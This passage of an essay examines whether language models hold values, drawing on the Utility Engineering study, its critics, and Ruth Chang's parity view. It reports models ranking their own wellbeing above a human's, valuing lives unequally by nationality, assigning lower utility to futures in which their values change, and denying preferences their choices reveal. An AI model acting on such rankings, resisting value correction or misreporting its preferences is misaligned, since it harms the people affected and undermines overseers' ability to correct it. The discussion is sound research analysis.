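where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If the means are 2 and 0, it does so about 98 per cent of the time.

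More capable models had clearer preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle, like Maurice's, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

The scale of these utilities comes from how reliably a model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from gambles. The two could easily disagree, since a person may pick $101 over $100 every time although the extra dollar hardly matters to her. So it matters that the utilities also fit gambles fairly well. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with a future election.

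In another test, Mazeika and colleagues used 20 scenarios in which each of two starting points could lead to either of two results, with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for the starting points better fitted the probabilities of reaching the results. The effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is some evidence that the models rank certain things as means to others, as Miriam does with the vaccine.

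Some of the rankings are disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by fitting the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utilities of outcomes involving *N* people from each country, then finding the numbers of people at which two countries' curves give equal utility. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the researchers asked about *implied* states of the world, so the answers may depend on what a model infers from a description as well as on what it favours. For example, someone told that ten people survived an accident might reasonably wonder how many others died.

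Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". If a value system is just a coherent ranking, their results support this for the models they tested, all from early 2025 or before. If values must also guide what a system does, the conclusion requires that the ranking found in the questionnaire also operates elsewhere. They provide some evidence that it does. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, although this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it chooses.

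Later work gives reasons for caution. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines whether a language model does better work when success will bring about an outcome it ranks highly. The experiment varies only the consequence promised for success on an open-ended task, and judges rate the results without knowing which consequence was promised. The paper reports a gap between utility and behaviour. It also describes an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. A person who cared about an outcome would usually try harder to secure it. But a model may already be doing its best, or may not believe the promise, so these results don't show that its rankings have no influence on what it does.

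The wording of a question can also create an apparent difference in values. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated another team's experiment on moral dilemmas, using four wordings of each. In the trolley dilemma, where one can sacrifice one person to save several, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time once the researcher reworded the question, as OpenAI's reasoning models did. The reasoning models therefore no longer stood out in that dilemma, although they did give more utilitarian answers to some other prompts. This is a reason not to rely on one way of asking, although the study was not a replication of *Utility Engineering*, and Mazeika and colleagues did run checks on their method.

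Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They question whether it is surprising that language models behave as utility theory says, given that developers fine-tune them by methods based on that theory. Such training may well explain some of the coherence, but explaining where a preference came from does not show that it isn't a value. Ines values the forest even though her concern for it began with an aunt who took her walking.

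If having values means *valuing* things, the inference needs much more. A language model would have to rank outcomes as it does because it takes some of them to merit care. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model whose choices favoured one country's people over another's might deny the preference when asked directly. They treat the choices as showing its real values. Watson would look first to a person's considered judgment, so on his view the denial might be better evidence of the model's values, if it has considered judgments. We could test whether good arguments change a model's rankings and mere insistence doesn't. A model that passed would be more like Ines than like her neighbour, who looks for a new argument whenever he loses an old one. But Tomás's choices match Ines's exactly, so no pattern of choices could establish whether a model values things in this sense.

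The same caution applies to a result about changing goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and found that larger models assigned lower utility to these futures when the two outcomes were further apart in utility. They say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. It also does not show whether a model would object to learning that it had been wrong.

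### Proposals to replace or supplement utility

Ruth Chang, who introduced the idea that two options can be on a par, thinks that the design of AI systems rests on two mistakes about value. Cheng reports Chang's February 2025 talk on these mistakes in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. One mistake is supposing that a machine can reliably achieve something good by pursuing a stand-in for it that we can describe without evaluating anything. For example, a company that wants the best candidates may build a program that looks for CVs like those of its present staff. The program will mark down good applicants from different backgrounds. Chang wants small, specialised systems that process facts about value directly.

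A defender of utility functions can agree with Chang about the program but deny that expected utility theory is at fault. We can assign utility to "the company hires the best candidate" instead of "the company hires someone with a similar CV". The machine will still need evidence about who is best, but it can use that evidence without making it the goal, as the stamp-collecting robot uses its sensors without trying to maximise their readings. If it learned that similar CVs reflected past prejudice, it would stop looking for them. The hard part is building a machine that understands "best" well enough to do this, and the defender has no advantage over Chang there.

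The other mistake, in Chang's view, is to assume that one option must be better than, worse than or as good as another. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics all depend on this assumption. She thinks options can instead be on a par, and that people can then *commit* to one of them, making it more valuable by putting themselves behind it. Or they can *drift*, choosing one without committing to it. A machine might predict which option a person would commit to, but the prediction would not give that option the extra value. Chang therefore thinks machines should leave hard choices to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project she now leads on designing machines that do this.

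Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that modern AI systems already weigh many complex possibilities. This misses Chang's point, because a system can weigh many considerations and still be unable to represent two options as on a par.

The defender can give a better answer by using the set of functions from the example of the forest and the concert hall. The forest scored 10 on one function and 5 on the other, and the hall scored 5 and 10. A machine could report a hard choice whenever its functions rank the options differently. Suppose the town then commits to the forest, and the commitment adds 6 to the forest's score on each function. The forest now scores 16 and 11 against the hall's 5 and 10, so it is better on both. However, committing to the hall would have raised the hall's scores to 11 and 16, and neither that result nor the forest's 16 and 11 is better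 on both functions. The functions can represent the effect of either commitment, but they don't determine which one the town should make. Chang could take this as support for her view that the choice belongs to people.

Smart and colleagues want researchers to start from a richer theory of what people value. They read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values, taken from research that cites four influential papers in the field. At least two people read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

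| What the papers do | Share of papers | How often readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave "values" undefined | 79% | 75% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Let preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Describe values thinly, without their social setting | 66% | 53% |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85 per cent, but the rates they list for fifteen questions average about 70 per cent. The findings about preferences and utility are much more reliable than the last two findings, on which the readers disagreed almost half the time.

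They suggest psychological theories of basic values as an alternative, but are more enthusiastic about anthropology. The anthropologist David Graeber suggested that value is how people represent to themselves the importance of what they do, in a form their society recognises. On a view like this, understanding Ines's concern for the forest would require knowing what forests mean where she lives and what people there count as respecting one. The approach resembles that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose criticism of relying on preferences was a starting point for the survey.

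According to Smart and colleagues, using preference optimisation to align AI systems commits people to the view that values are individual, abstract, static and reducible to a single kind. A defender of expected utility theory will reply that the theory implies none of this. Broome applies it to what is better for a whole population, and Ada's ranking combines wildness with public access. A person's utilities can change, and they can concern things as local as an apple left in a bowl for another guest. Anthropologists may be best placed to say which differences between outcomes matter to someone, and a utility function can then include them. The defender can add that Smart and colleagues offer no rule for decisions under risk, such as how much damage to accept from a firebreak.

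But the survey does expose a weakness in how people use utility functions, even if the theory isn't responsible for it. Developers often train a language model by asking raters which of two answers they prefer, fitting a function to their choices, and then rewarding the model for answers that score highly. The function summarizes the raters' choices, but the developers treat it as a measure of what the raters value and make it the goal of the training. Suppose raters have a minute to compare two answers about a medicine, and usually pick the shorter one because it is easier to read. The function describes their choices correctly, but the training will reward the model for leaving out a warning about the dose, even though the raters would say in a calmer moment that the warning matters more than brevity.
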